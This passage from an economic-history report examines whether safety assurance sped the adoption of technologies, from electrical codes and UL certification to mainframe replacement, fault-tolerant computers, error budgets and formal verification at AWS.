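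This account rested mostly on national totals until Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, examined North Carolina's records of 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron compared changes in mills that electrified with changes in mills that did not, and found that electrification raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity, which also counts capital and energy, by 9%. This comparison rules out lasting differences between mills, such as a good site, as the cause of the gains, but not other changes that happened when a mill electrified, such as the arrival of a new manager. Mills that ran wholly on electricity were considerably more productive than those that kept steam or water power alongside it, as the standard account predicts.

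Electric drive changed the reliability of factories as well as their layout. Under the old system, a failed shaft could stop a room or even the whole factory. With group drive it stopped only one shop, and with unit drive a failed motor stopped only one machine. But David and Wright note that electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption, which led employers to value experienced and dependable workers more. The gain in reliability came with the redesign of the factory and needed no separate testing programme, so its value cannot be separated from that of the redesign in the productivity figures.

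### Fires and the first rules

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers in a letter that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, which reprints the letter, reports that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills that one group of insurers covered. The two accounts may describe the same fires, and neither distinguishes minor damage from the loss of a building.

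The New York Board of Fire Underwriters responded in October 1881 with a short list of rules. To prevent overheating, wires had to have 50% more conductivity than the lamps required. They also needed a double coating of approved insulation. Installers had to keep wires at least 2.5 inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps, which make light by sending a current across a gap between two rods. New York's first central power station opened the following year, so at least in that city, the rules came before most of the customers.

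The danger of fire worried the people selling electricity. In January 1882, the Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #1* said that fires from arc lights had prejudiced insurers and that "we must suffer in consequence" until experience proved Edison's system superior. This is good evidence that a supplier thought insurers could hold back its business, though the company also had an interest in blaming a rival kind of lamp. *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters* asked in May 1883 for a copy of the form the board used when it approved wiring, so inspection had evidently become a routine part of the business by then.

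Insurers elsewhere wrote their own rules, and by 1896 the country had five conflicting electrical codes. According to Earley, this made it hard to manufacture for a national market or to train electricians. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the electric lighting companies' association, raised another problem at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in New York in March 1896. According to the minutes, he complained that companies like his were often told to throw out large stocks of material because the rules no longer allowed it. His association had been trying to agree on a single code with the insurers since 1890. An early joint committee had produced one, but the committee's president never reconvened it, and the insurers then amended the rules without the electrical companies.

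The conference led to the first *National Electrical Code* in 1897, after the drafters sent the text to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* describes itself as the joint work of electrical, insurance and architectural bodies. The lighting companies' persistence suggests they expected a common code to help them sell electricity. But Wilmerding complained that the rules kept changing, not that they were too lax, and any stable standard could have given the companies much of what they wanted, even if it made wiring no safer.

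Safety rules could also be a burden. One speaker at the conference warned that rules that made wiring too expensive would "stagnate the whole business", and said that the Board of Trade had done this in London. The speaker also pointed out that people who did not build workshops and install wires would pay no premiums, so insurers had their own reason to avoid such rules.

### How certification worked

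An electrical code sets out how to install a switch, but following it doesn't ensure that the switch itself is well made. William Merrill, an engineer who inspected buildings for fire insurers in Boston, proposed testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but his employers turned him down. He got his chance at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where builders had run miles of new wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the company Merrill founded, insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought him in to inspect the wiring and wrote the policies at least partly because of what he found.

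Manufacturers he had met at the fair then asked him how they could confirm that their products were safe. With money from insurers and some of these manufacturers, Merrill set up a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* puts the value of its equipment at $350. It reported its first test, of an asbestos paper sold as insulation, on 24 March 1894, and became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, a few years later. By the 1910s its certification worked roughly as follows:

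1. A manufacturer applied, sent samples and paid a fee, which it owed whether or not the product passed.
2. Engineers tried to make the product fail, for example by burning, corroding or dropping it. In 1916 this took a month on average. About half of the products passed.
3. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the findings.
4. UL reported the products that passed to its branches and to subscribing insurers. Under the label service, which began in 1906, its inspectors also visited the factory to check that later batches matched the sample, and the products carried a UL label.
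5. An electrician installed the approved products according to the code, and an inspector, usually from the insurance industry, checked the building.
6. The insurer decided whether to cover the building and what to charge.

The steps depended on one another. In 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters published a supplement to the code that listed approved fittings, so that electricians would know in advance what an inspector would accept. That same year, the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised customers to write both the code and the approved fittings into every contract for electrical work, so a factory owner could demand safe wiring without knowing anything about electricity.

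This arrangement solved part of the problem that Catalini and colleagues describe, in which a firm skips verification because others bear the loss. A fire insurer bore the loss and could pass the cost of bad wiring back to the owner by charging more or refusing cover. The original label dealt mainly with fire, the risk these insurers covered. UL began systematically inspecting machines for danger to life as well as to property only in 1914, when a bureau of insurers concerned with workplace injuries made an arrangement with it. Workers had faced electric shocks for decades by then, but fire insurers did not pay for those injuries.

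UL was less independent than its label implied. Until 1917 it relied partly on money from insurers, and afterwards on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. It charged them whether or not a product passed, which reduced the temptation to be lenient, and a pass rate of about half suggests that the tests were somewhat strict. But that figure, like most of the evidence about how well the system worked, comes from the company's own history.

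### Whether certification sped adoption

The World's Fair is the clearest case in which assurance seems to have enabled a use of electricity, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The threat of losing insurance also led the fair's director to strengthen the fire brigade and water supply and to order more rigorous inspections, and these measures may have persuaded the insurers as much as Merrill did. The organisers might still have used electric light if the insurers had refused, since the fair had been planned around it.

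Lower premiums would be better evidence, because they would have given every factory owner a reason to electrify. Devine reports that many manufacturers did pay less for fire insurance after they installed group drive, but attributes this to changes in the buildings rather than to certified wiring. The old belts passed between floors through holes that let fire spread, and electric power allowed owners to close the holes. Devine gives no figure for the reduction, and cites an 1898 publication by Westinghouse, which sold electric motors. Electricity also replaced gas lighting, which was dangerous, so an owner could install imperfect wiring and still end up with a safer building.

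Factory figures show no sign that electrification accelerated when certification arrived, as it should have if a lack of certification had been the main obstacle. Electric motor capacity roughly tripled between 1899 and 1904, before UL had a label service, and tripled again between 1904 and 1909, when the service was getting under way. This test is crude. The figures are five years apart, and because a technology's growth usually slows as it spreads, the label could have kept up a pace that would otherwise have fallen.

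UL's labels multiplied later, from 50 million in all of 1915 to 50 million a month by 1923. That is a twelvefold increase, while electric motor capacity in factories only tripled between 1914 and 1925. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of the labels went on other goods, such as roofing and fire hoses. Still, certification seems more to have spread across existing markets than to have been a precondition for creating them.

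Damron cites an estimate that only 10% of American farms had electricity by 1930, when electricity supplied about 80% of factory power. Farmers could buy the same labelled switches and follow the same code as city dwellers, so a lack of certified equipment is unlikely to explain the gap. The cost of running lines to scattered customers is a better explanation, and it would also have favoured electrification in growing cities, where customers were closer together. Similarly, Damron found that outside the textile industry, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 km away. Factories in between were not more likely to have it than the most distant group.

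Damron's other evidence also points to cost. Steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which had sunk more money into their existing power. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital. Damron takes four explanations from earlier economists: the time needed to learn the technology, unsuitable early equipment, expensive purchased power and the difficulty of converting old buildings. Fear of fire is not among them, perhaps partly because the surviving records list horsepower and wages but not the insurance terms factories were offered.

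Certification fits within the standard account. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, includes new regulatory frameworks among the many complements that a general purpose technology needs, along with new skills, buildings and forms of organisation, which usually take decades to put in place. But a necessary complement doesn't always limit how fast a technology spreads. Insurers' rules, approved parts and inspections were largely in place by 1900, before most factory electrification took place. Certification probably mattered most for lighting in the 1880s and 1890s, when the hazard was new and insurers were deciding what to accept. The spread of motors in factories then depended on cheaper power and new buildings.

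Some electricians thought that insurers' inspectors slowed them down. An article in IAEI Magazine, published by the electrical inspectors' association, argued that inspectors whose only job was to prevent fires had fallen into a habit of prohibiting things, and that people in the trade felt they had to overcome the inspectors to make progress. An inspector is blamed for a fire in a building he has passed but gets no credit for allowing a useful installation. Better tests might have made inspectors less reluctant by giving them a reason to approve new equipment.

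Electricity also spread before it was safe. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, a book copyrighted by UL, conceded that wider use had brought "widening hazard" and that electricity killed many people and destroyed a lot of property every year. Each installation could still have become much safer, since the number of installations had grown so much.

### Research and institutions

Most of the evidence so far concerns institutions such as codes, labels and inspections. The effect of research into safer electrical equipment is harder to isolate, but a few inventions show what it added.

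In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, invited bids for electric power. Devine recounts that General Electric offered a new kind of alternating-current motor that did not produce sparks, which were dangerous in air full of cotton lint. The mill accepted the bid although it was the most expensive. Safety may well have helped sell the motor, but the motor would also hang from the ceiling, where it took up no floor space, and the proposed layout kept dirt out of the air. Because of these other advantages, one cannot tell from this case how much safety alone mattered to the mill.

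Fuses are a clearer example of a pure safety device, because a fuse only cuts off a circuit when the current is too high. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) traces them from the earliest domestic wiring to the screw-in fuses of the 1890s. The first screw-in fuses were expensive, so many had a replaceable link, and they became disposable only as manufacturing costs fell. Householders could defeat them by fitting a fuse with too high a rating or bridging the socket with a penny. The 1940 code required new installations to use a tamper-resistant type. Home circuit breakers, which need no replacement after they trip, appeared in the 1930s and became standard in new houses only by about 1960. These breakers cannot have caused the electrification of factories, which was largely complete by 1929. Basic protection was available from the start, and later research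 mostly made existing use safer and more convenient.

Institutions could also go wrong when the research behind them was unsettled, and an insurer's rule carried the same authority whether or not the evidence for it was good. Dini describes a dispute in the early 1890s over whether to ground the neutral wire, which means connecting one of the supply wires to the earth. New York's fire insurers condemned it as dangerous, while Edison's utilities favoured it. Grounding the neutral is now standard in American homes.

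Testing worked best where it showed manufacturers what to fix. Merrill recalled that after UL criticised several automatic sprinklers in one of its first reports, their makers came to see him and began making the improvements the report indicated. This resembles the training route from assurance to diffusion, in which finding a fault leads to a better product. Sprinklers are not electrical goods, but UL used much the same process for both.

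The strongest evidence that tests can increase adoption comes from asbestos, the material in UL's first report. Merrill found that asbestos paper was fireproof but unsuitable as an electrical insulator. UL acknowledges in its history that its work, along with that of other fire experts, later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It credits asbestos with saving many lives from fire, but inhaling its fibres during mining, manufacture or removal killed people. The tests were right about fire, but nobody had tested whether the fibres were harmful, so the results encouraged builders to install a dangerous material.

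## Historical case: business computing

Businesses that replaced their mainframe computers in the 1990s mostly had to find out for themselves whether the new systems would work, whereas factory owners buying electrical fittings could rely on insurers' tests. The mainframe replacements are unusually well documented because a research firm surveyed the same businesses year after year.

Businesses used mainframes, which are large central computers, for work such as payroll, airline reservations and cash machine networks. In the late 1980s, suppliers began to offer an alternative called client/server computing, in which staff use personal computers (clients) to request data over a network from shared machines smaller than a mainframe (servers). It was meant to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a personal computer, and technologists expected businesses to switch quickly.

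### Who switched, and when

Bresnahan and Greenstein tested this expectation in the 1996 study that also set out their idea of co-invention. They followed 12,545 US establishments, mostly the data centres of large organisations, from 1989 to 1994. All had a mainframe at the start, and together they made up nearly 60% of the country's large-scale computer users.

By 1994, 7,515 of the establishments (60%) had begun to install servers, but only 1,857 (15%) had retired their last mainframe. Both counts are incomplete because 2,549 establishments left the surveys. Some closed, some moved their computing elsewhere and some stopped answering, and nobody recorded what they did next. The figure of 7,515 also treats any small computer that the data centre managed as a server, even one that might have served a single engineer. On a narrower definition, based on the software each machine ran, 5,316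 establishments had begun to install servers.

Bresnahan and Greenstein compared seven explanations for why some establishments switched later than others:

| Explanation | Who should switch late | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits decide | Sites with simple systems, which have least to gain | Simple sites switched first |
| Size decides | Large sites, because early servers were small | No clear pattern |
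| Lock-in | Sites that depend on the mainframe maker's software | They started late but did not finish late |
| Thin software markets | Sites whose programs have too few buyers for suppliers to rewrite them | Sites with other suppliers' single-system software finished late |
| Obstructive computer departments | Sites that write much of their own software, from start to finish | Complex sites of this kind started late but did not finish late |
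| Unusual software | The same sites, but only until they learn to rewrite their programs | Fits the evidence slightly better than obstruction |
| Co-invention costs | Sites whose computers are most bound up with how the organisation works | They started late and finished late |

They judged each site's complexity by the software its computing manager named as important in 1989. They then estimated how each characteristic affected the wait for a first server and for the removal of the last mainframe. Scientific sites, which mainly used computers for calculation, moved fastest. If scientific programs made up a quarter of a site's software, its expected wait for a first server was about 13% shorter. Sites that had written their own database and communications systems were the slowest, and their waits differed from those of scientific sites by more than 25%.

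Oil, chemicals and electronics firms started and finished switching early, while banks, insurers and state governments did both late. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that the organisations with the most to gain in the long run switched last, because they had to redesign jobs and procedures as well as replace machines. A bank could learn little about its own problems from an oil company's early trials, so later adopters had to work out much of the solution themselves.

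Two economists who commented on the study accepted much of this but questioned how firmly the data supported it. Kenneth Flamm noted that the study did not directly measure how complex a site's software was or how much it cost to change, so co-invention costs were an interpretation of the pattern. He added that a firm that hired another company's mainframe would look like one that had moved to servers. David Brownstone noted that the study had no price data. He argued that waiting was also sensible if firms expected switching to become easier, so slow adoption did not by itself show that the market had failed.

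### Reliability as a reason to wait

Early servers and networks were hard to make as reliable and secure as mainframes. A skilled programmer could overcome many of the problems, but most data centres employed people who knew mainframes, and people who understood the new systems usually cost more to hire. Bresnahan and Greenstein count this among the costs of co-invention, so their study does not separate the cost of making a system dependable from the cost of reorganising work around it.

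The effects of reorganisation and of caution about reliability would be hard to separate, because the slowest sites had reasons to worry about both. Bresnahan and Greenstein treat heavy use of communications software as a sign that computers were deeply embedded in the organisation. But the same software is typical of reservation systems and cash machines, where a failure stops the business from serving customers, whereas a laboratory can usually rerun a failed calculation. Some of the delay they attribute to reorganisation may therefore have been caution about reliability.

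Their clearest evidence that dependability mattered is that the rate at which sites retired their last mainframe accelerated more than the rate at which they bought their first server. They attribute this to client/server systems becoming more reliable and secure, which made it less risky to give up the mainframe. If they are right, better assurance had more effect on whether firms depended entirely on the new technology than on whether firms tried it. However, their model includes no measure of reliability, and falling prices or better software could have produced the same acceleration.

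Firms also had reason to be careful because they could not recover most of what they spent. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) cites an estimate that businesses treated about four fifths of the cost of a large computing project as irreversible, since a firm can resell a computer but not the time its staff spent on new programs and procedures. The paper also found that when client/server systems arrived, many buyers put off both expanding their mainframes and buying the new systems while they waited for the new systems to mature.

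### Running two systems in parallel

A firm that did switch could limit the risk by keeping its old system running alongside the new one until the new one had proved dependable. In the meantime, staff learned to use the new system, programmers saw how it performed in real conditions, and the firm could go back if it failed. This duplication was expensive. According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, it could involve computers and software costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and last for many months.

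Parallel running is one way users verify a new system, and research that shortened it would make switching more attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old system costs $400,000 a year to run and that replacing it saves $200,000 a year. If the firm needs nine months of parallel running, it spends an extra $300,000, which takes a year and a half to recover. If better tests cut the overlap to three months, it spends an extra $100,000, which takes six months to recover.

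The surveys did not ask about parallel running, so Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred it when a site's computing capacity rose in one year and fell in the next. By this measure, 10% to 11% of sites ran systems in parallel each year in the late mainframe era. Only about 8% did in the 1990s, even though many more sites were changing to a different kind of computer.

Bresnahan and Greenstein see two opposing forces behind these figures. Moving to a new kind of computer is riskier than upgrading an old one, which should have led more firms to run both systems in parallel as a precaution. But programs for client/server systems may have been easier to develop and correct, so firms may have had less need for parallel running. They lean towards the view that switching became easier. In their statistical model, sites that began later were more likely to cut mainframe capacity in the same year that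 they added servers, and less likely to wait until the following year.

The raw counts suggest the opposite. Same-year switches fell from 273 in 1988–90 to 167 in 1992–94, while switches that took until the following year rose from 84 to 165. The model allows for differences between sites and for the year each began, which may explain why its result differs from the raw counts. But sites that began late had less time to complete a slow switch before the data ended, which could make switching look easier than it was.

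The measure also misses long overlaps. If a firm added servers in 1990 and kept its mainframe at full capacity until 1993, its capacity did not fall the following year, so the study does not count it as running systems in parallel. At the end of 1994, sites with both kinds of computer were the largest group, ahead of those with only mainframes. The fall to 8% could mean that firms trusted the new systems sooner, or that they trusted them so little that they kept their mainframes for years. These figures cannot show whether better assurance shortened the switch.

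### Computers that tolerate faults

Some suppliers sold dependability as a product. The best-known was Tandem, a California company founded in 1974, whose NonStop computers divided their work among two or more processors. If one processor failed, the others took over and users noticed nothing. Businesses had previously achieved something similar by buying two conventional computers and leaving one idle as a spare. Tandem's *1982 Annual Report* points out that this doubled the cost of hardware, whereas all the processors in a NonStop system did useful work.

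Tandem kept studying dependability after it began selling its first machines. Jim Gray, a computer scientist there, worked on keeping data correct when a computer fails. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) set out the properties that a change to a database should have. The change should happen completely or not at all, leave the data consistent, and survive later failures. For example, if a computer stops halfway through a bank transfer, the money should not leave one account without reaching the other.

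*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explains how the machines kept running. Engineers divided the system into modules that either worked correctly or stopped at once, so a faulty module could not corrupt the rest. A partner then repeated the failed operation. This worked even for many software errors, because most errors that survive testing depend on rare conditions, such as two events happening at almost the same moment. In one Tandem program, repeating the operation succeeded after 131 of 132 faults.

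Gray reports that well-managed conventional systems failed about once every two weeks and took about 90 minutes to recover from a typical failure. Tandem's systems failed about once every four years, allowing for failures that customers did not report. Gray worked for Tandem, but four large customers that kept careful records had similar results.

Most of the remaining failures came from outside the hardware. Gray excluded early faults in new products and failures at sites that had not duplicated their disks. Of the rest, 42% came from administration, such as maintenance and operators' mistakes, 25% from software and only 18% from hardware. Many failures came from known software faults that customers had not yet corrected, but changing a working system could also make it fail. Despite the supplier's research, users still had to do the work of running the system well.

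Tandem's revenue rose from $24.3 million in 1978 to $312.1 million in 1982, when 599 organisations used its computers. Year-on-year revenue growth then slowed to 20.4% in the first quarter of 1986 (Tandem, 1986) and 8.4% in the first quarter of 1991, according to *Tandem Computers*, a stockbroker's note (Rooney, 1991). By 1999 NonStop computers reportedly handled 80% of the world's cash machines and 66% of credit card transactions. Those shares come from Stanford University's *Tandem & NonStop Computing* (2003), a student project that repeats an earlier study's figures with no account of how they were measured.

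Some customers did buy the computers for their dependability. Cable Data, which billed 12 million cable television subscribers, said in Tandem's report that it could not tolerate lost data or computer failures. Tandem said such customers had become more common as businesses moved from processing records in overnight batches to serving customers directly through the computer. A failure during batch processing was a nuisance, and the business could often make up the lost time, but a failure while serving customers stopped trade. This matches the economic models, in which assurance affects adoption when failures are expensive and the user bears the loss.

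Tandem's computers also attracted customers for reasons other than dependability. According to a company history, *Tandem Computers Inc*, customers liked being able to start with two processors and add more without changing their software. The retailer Tandy said that it needed computers it could link quickly across more than 4,400 stores. Tandem also sold help with co-invention along with its machines. It assigned half of its staff to supporting customers, and in 1982 it reviewed about 150 of their applications and recommended improvements.

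Tandem also claimed to charge no premium for fault tolerance, so its sales do not show how much extra customers would have paid for it. They also do not show how many of these businesses would have used conventional computers for the same work without Tandem. Some had already done so by keeping a second computer idle as a backup, and for them Tandem's machines made an existing use cheaper and safer.

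### Encryption for online payment

Encryption of card payments is a form of assurance that required almost nothing of the customer. It scrambles a card number so that anyone who intercepts it cannot read it. In the 1970s, cryptographers published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages. In the mid-1990s, Netscape built SSL, a system that used these methods, into its web browser, so shoppers did not have to install or learn anything.

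Online shopping grew rapidly afterwards but still made up less than 1% of US retail sales at the end of 1999. It is unclear how much encryption contributed to this growth, because web browsers, home internet connections and online shops all spread in the same years. US law also limited a cardholder's loss from fraudulent charges to $50. Banks and merchants bore most of the remaining risk, so they had more reason than shoppers to insist on encryption.

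In 1996 Visa and Mastercard announced SET, which was more secure than SSL because it also hid the card number from the shop and checked the cardholder's identity. But SET failed to spread. Shoppers had to install special software and obtain a digital certificate, and few did, while SSL required far less effort. Stronger assurance can therefore slow adoption if it makes more work for users.

Encryption also left other obstacles. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, attributes the slow start of electronic commerce partly to co-invention, since firms that trade through linked computers have to change their procedures together. A secure payment also doesn't guarantee delivery. Bresnahan and Yin (2017), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, argue that information systems can create trust by recording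 which sellers deliver on time and which buyers pay. Such records also provide assurance, but more about the people in a transaction than about the technology.

### Technologies that needed little co-invention

The personal computer spread without most of this work. Bresnahan observes that a firm could give a clerk a spreadsheet program without changing the clerk's job. Training cost little compared with redesigning a department. He puts word processing, email and web browsers in the same group. A shortage of other users held these products back at first. Few people want email until their colleagues have it, and few companies write programs for a computer that nobody owns. Once enough people used these products, adoption could accelerate without any reorganisation.

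Bresnahan predicted in 2002 that mobile devices would spread in the same way, and smartphones later did. He expected systems that linked whole organisations to take much longer. Early adopters of such systems had typically spent about five years working out how to use them, and later adopters had needed perhaps five more.

Bresnahan attributes the difference to how much each technology changes an organisation, but the consequences of failure also differ. Early personal computers crashed often, but usually only one person lost some unsaved work, and that person noticed at once and could redo it. The doctors in the AI Futures Project's example, who used ChatGPT without involving their hospitals, were in a similar position.

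Firms can also begin with uses that already allow for error. Bresnahan and Yin found that early business uses of very large data sets included detecting credit card fraud, assessing insurance risks and predicting engine failures. People in these fields already worked with probabilities. A bank that had staff to investigate suspicious payments could install a better fraud detector without changing the rest of the process. In such cases the user needs to know only that the new system is better on average than the old one, which is much easier to establish than whether a particular answer is right.

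Bresnahan and Yin add that tools for programmers improve faster than software for whole organisations, partly because the inventor and the customer are both programmers and understand the same problem. A tool's success among programmers is therefore weak evidence that it will spread as quickly elsewhere.

Where co-invention is expensive, firms spend much more on it than on the original technology. Bresnahan estimates that buyers of information technology spend roughly three to ten times as much as sellers on technical work, such as writing and maintaining their own programs. Inventing new products and ways of working costs roughly three to ten times as much as all the technical work by buyers and sellers together. On these figures, technical work is about 9% to 25% of the total, so assurance research that only made it cheaper would leave at least three quarters of the cost unchanged. Such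 research could still have a large effect if firms would not start reorganising until they trusted the system.

Uses that spread easily may also create little of the value. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, distinguish incremental co-invention, such as adding an app to an existing shop's business, from novel co-invention, which creates a new kind of product or service. According to Greenstein's summary of the results in Digitopoly, *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, incremental co-invention accounted for about 6% of the value among 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps in 2013. Even if all the value created by smaller firms outside the sample was incremental, the incremental share would be below 18%.

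Incremental co-invention was common because it was cheap and its benefits were easy to predict. Its returns were roughly proportional to the size of a firm's existing business. Among more than 2,000 radio stations, those with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013. Novel co-invention was expensive and usually failed, but the few successes were enormous. Netflix took more than seven years to find a predictable and reliable way to stream films to large numbers of customers. This suggests that reliability can be part of the invention, and that the number of adopters may be a poor measure of the value a technology has created.

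These results cover the private value of leading products, so they leave out most failures and any benefit that customers did not pay for. Media, entertainment and retail accounted for 97% of the value from novel co-invention, while health care and most of manufacturing were absent. Mistakes in those two sectors can be dangerous, which might have kept firms from trying ambitious uses. But hospitals and factories also had less to gain from targeted advertising, which produced much of the value online. The study does not test either explanation.

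## Observational studies of software engineering

Software development offers better evidence about the effects of testing than the histories of electrification and business computing, which rarely separate better testing from the other changes that came with it. Software teams' tools record each change to a program and often the tests it passed, so researchers can study whether more testing goes with faster work, more careful work, or both. Most of these studies cover conventional software, although the newest surveys include programmers who use AI.

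### Error budgets

Google has an explicit rule, called an error budget, for turning reliability into speed. It is used in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. Developers want to release new features quickly, but every release risks an outage, which reliability engineers want to avoid. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's handbook on the discipline, explains how the two groups use the error budget to settle this dispute.

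Product managers set a target for the share of time a service must work, and the failure the target permits is the error budget. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers may release changes until the budget is used up, and then they stop releasing and work on testing and resilience. Google usually sets its budgets by the quarter. It usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because a worldwide service is rarely down everywhere at once.

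Suppose, with invented figures, that each release causes an average of 4 minutes of failure, so ten releases in a month use up 40 of the 43.2 minutes. If better tests halve the average to 2 minutes, the team can make 21 releases a month with about the same downtime (42 minutes), or stay at ten and cut downtime to 20 minutes. Better testing can therefore let a team release more often, reduce downtime, or do some of both.

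Google favours speed over extra reliability. It treats a service's reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because a service that greatly exceeds its target has missed chances to add features. Trading surplus reliability for features resembles risk compensation, except that Google does it deliberately and sets a limit. Google also argues that users gain little from extreme reliability. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time, yet each improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

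The same rule can make developers more careful. When the error budget is nearly used up, they ask for more testing themselves, since another failure would delay their launch. This works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop releases. The company can also loosen the target to move faster, so an error budget protects customers only as much as the company wants.

An error budget works best for everyday failures, because it counts failures regardless of how much harm each one does. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to display profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. In the second case, Google would shut down the whole service while engineers fixed the fault. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* similarly names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the principle that perfect reliability is the wrong target. Google's account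 shows how an error budget speeds up releases but gives no figures for how much.

### Automated tests

Under continuous integration, developers frequently merge their work into a shared program, and a server automatically builds the program and tests each change. In *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues (2015) studied 246 projects that adopted a continuous integration service. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and anyone can propose a change to a project through a pull request, which the project's core developers accept or reject.

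After adopting continuous integration, the projects accepted more pull requests. Core developers also reported more bugs, but users did not, so the teams were probably finding more of the faults in their code rather than introducing more. The teams therefore seem to have handled more work without becoming less careful.

However, accepted changes reach users only after a release. Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza (2018), in *Studying the Impact of Adopting Continuous Integration on the Delivery Time of Pull Requests*, examined 162,653 pull requests from 87 GitHub projects. Only 51.3% of the projects delivered accepted changes more quickly after adopting continuous integration. A major reason was that people submitted many more changes, which then had to wait for a release. Automated testing may thus increase how much work a project completes without shortening the wait for any particular feature.

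Test-driven development requires programmers to write an automated test before the code that has to pass it. *Realizing Quality Improvement through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that used the method with similar teams that did not. The four teams had 40% to 90% fewer defects before release for a given amount of code, but managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer.

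The teams might have recovered this time later by having fewer faults to repair. If a project that would normally take 20 weeks takes 25% longer, the method saves time overall only if it avoids more than five weeks of later work. The study did not measure whether the teams saved time overall. Its clearest finding is that they produced better code but took longer at the start.

Continuous integration and test-driven development probably affect speed differently because of who does the work. With continuous integration, a server runs the tests, with little extra work for the programmer. Test-driven development adds work to every new piece of code. In the checking example from the economic models, continuous integration is closer to a check that takes less effort, and test-driven development is closer to one that is more accurate but takes more effort.

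### Good tests or good teams

None of these researchers assigned testing practices at random. A project might adopt continuous integration because it is growing, or because a capable new developer has joined, and either could lead it to accept more pull requests. Comparing a project with its own past cannot rule out these explanations, and Damron's comparison of cotton mills had the same limitation. In the test-driven development study, the teams willing to try a demanding method may already have been more skilled or careful.

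Surveys have the same weakness. DORA, a Google Cloud research group, has studied software delivery since 2013. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) used answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals to sort teams into seven types. The two best types, which made up about 40% of respondents, combined fast delivery with stable software. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth, but a Google guide to site reliability engineering calls the pace of releases and reliability "two often competing demands".

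Both can be correct, because one compares different teams and the other concerns changes within a single team. Teams with better tools, staff and software design may be faster and more reliable than other teams. But any one of those teams would still take more risk if it released more often without improving its methods, which is why Google needs error budgets. In DORA's survey, 15% of respondents belonged to a group that had stable software but delivered it slowly, so stability is evidently not enough to make a team fast. The survey also cannot establish how much of the best teams' success came from testing.

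### Formal verification at Amazon

A test checks only the cases somebody runs, whereas formal verification uses mathematical methods to check that a system obeys stated rules in every case that a model of it covers. The best-known industrial example is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents storage and computing power to other organisations. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes the company's use of these methods since 2011.

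AWS engineers described their designs precisely in a language called TLA+. A program called a model checker then explored the sequences of events that each design allowed and reported any that broke a rule, such as "never lose saved data". In the database DynamoDB, it found a fault that could lose data after a particular series of failures and recoveries. Engineers had missed the fault during design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps.

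Newcombe and colleagues also report that verification made engineers bolder. For example, locks in a database prevent errors by stopping two processes from altering the same data at once, but they make processes wait. AWS engineers removed or narrowed some locks, and say they would not have dared to do so without model checking. In other cases the model checker found faults in proposed optimisations and so prevented those changes.

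Brooker and Desai (2025) quantify one such improvement in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*. Computers that share a database must exchange messages before they all treat a change as final. While modelling this process for the Aurora database, engineers found a way to cut the exchange from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without weakening its safety guarantees. This reduced one source of delay by 25%, though the effect on a customer's whole application would be smaller. The gain came partly from understanding the design better, so the same work improved both assurance and performance.

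Verification also helped AWS offer customers a stronger guarantee. For a short time after a customer replaced a file in S3, AWS's storage service, the customer could still receive the old version. Customers who could not tolerate old data had to write software to work around the problem. AWS later used formal models to redesign S3 so that customers would always receive the latest version. Here, assurance by a supplier reduced co-invention by users, although Brooker and Desai do not measure whether it attracted more customers.

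All this evidence comes from AWS employees writing about their own company. They had good reason to describe projects that went well, and they did not compare them with similar projects that used only ordinary testing. TLA+ checks the design, so programmers can still introduce faults when they write the code. AWS also has unusually strong reasons to pay for verification, because many organisations depend on its storage and databases.

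Few other companies have followed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Software Systems* (2025) reports that formal specifications have not spread widely, partly because many practitioners find them hard to write. AI could reduce this work, as it already has for machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But the National Academies note that a person must still decide what the software should do. If a payment system's specification omits refunds, a proof that the system follows it does not show that refunds work correctly.

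### Programmers who use AI

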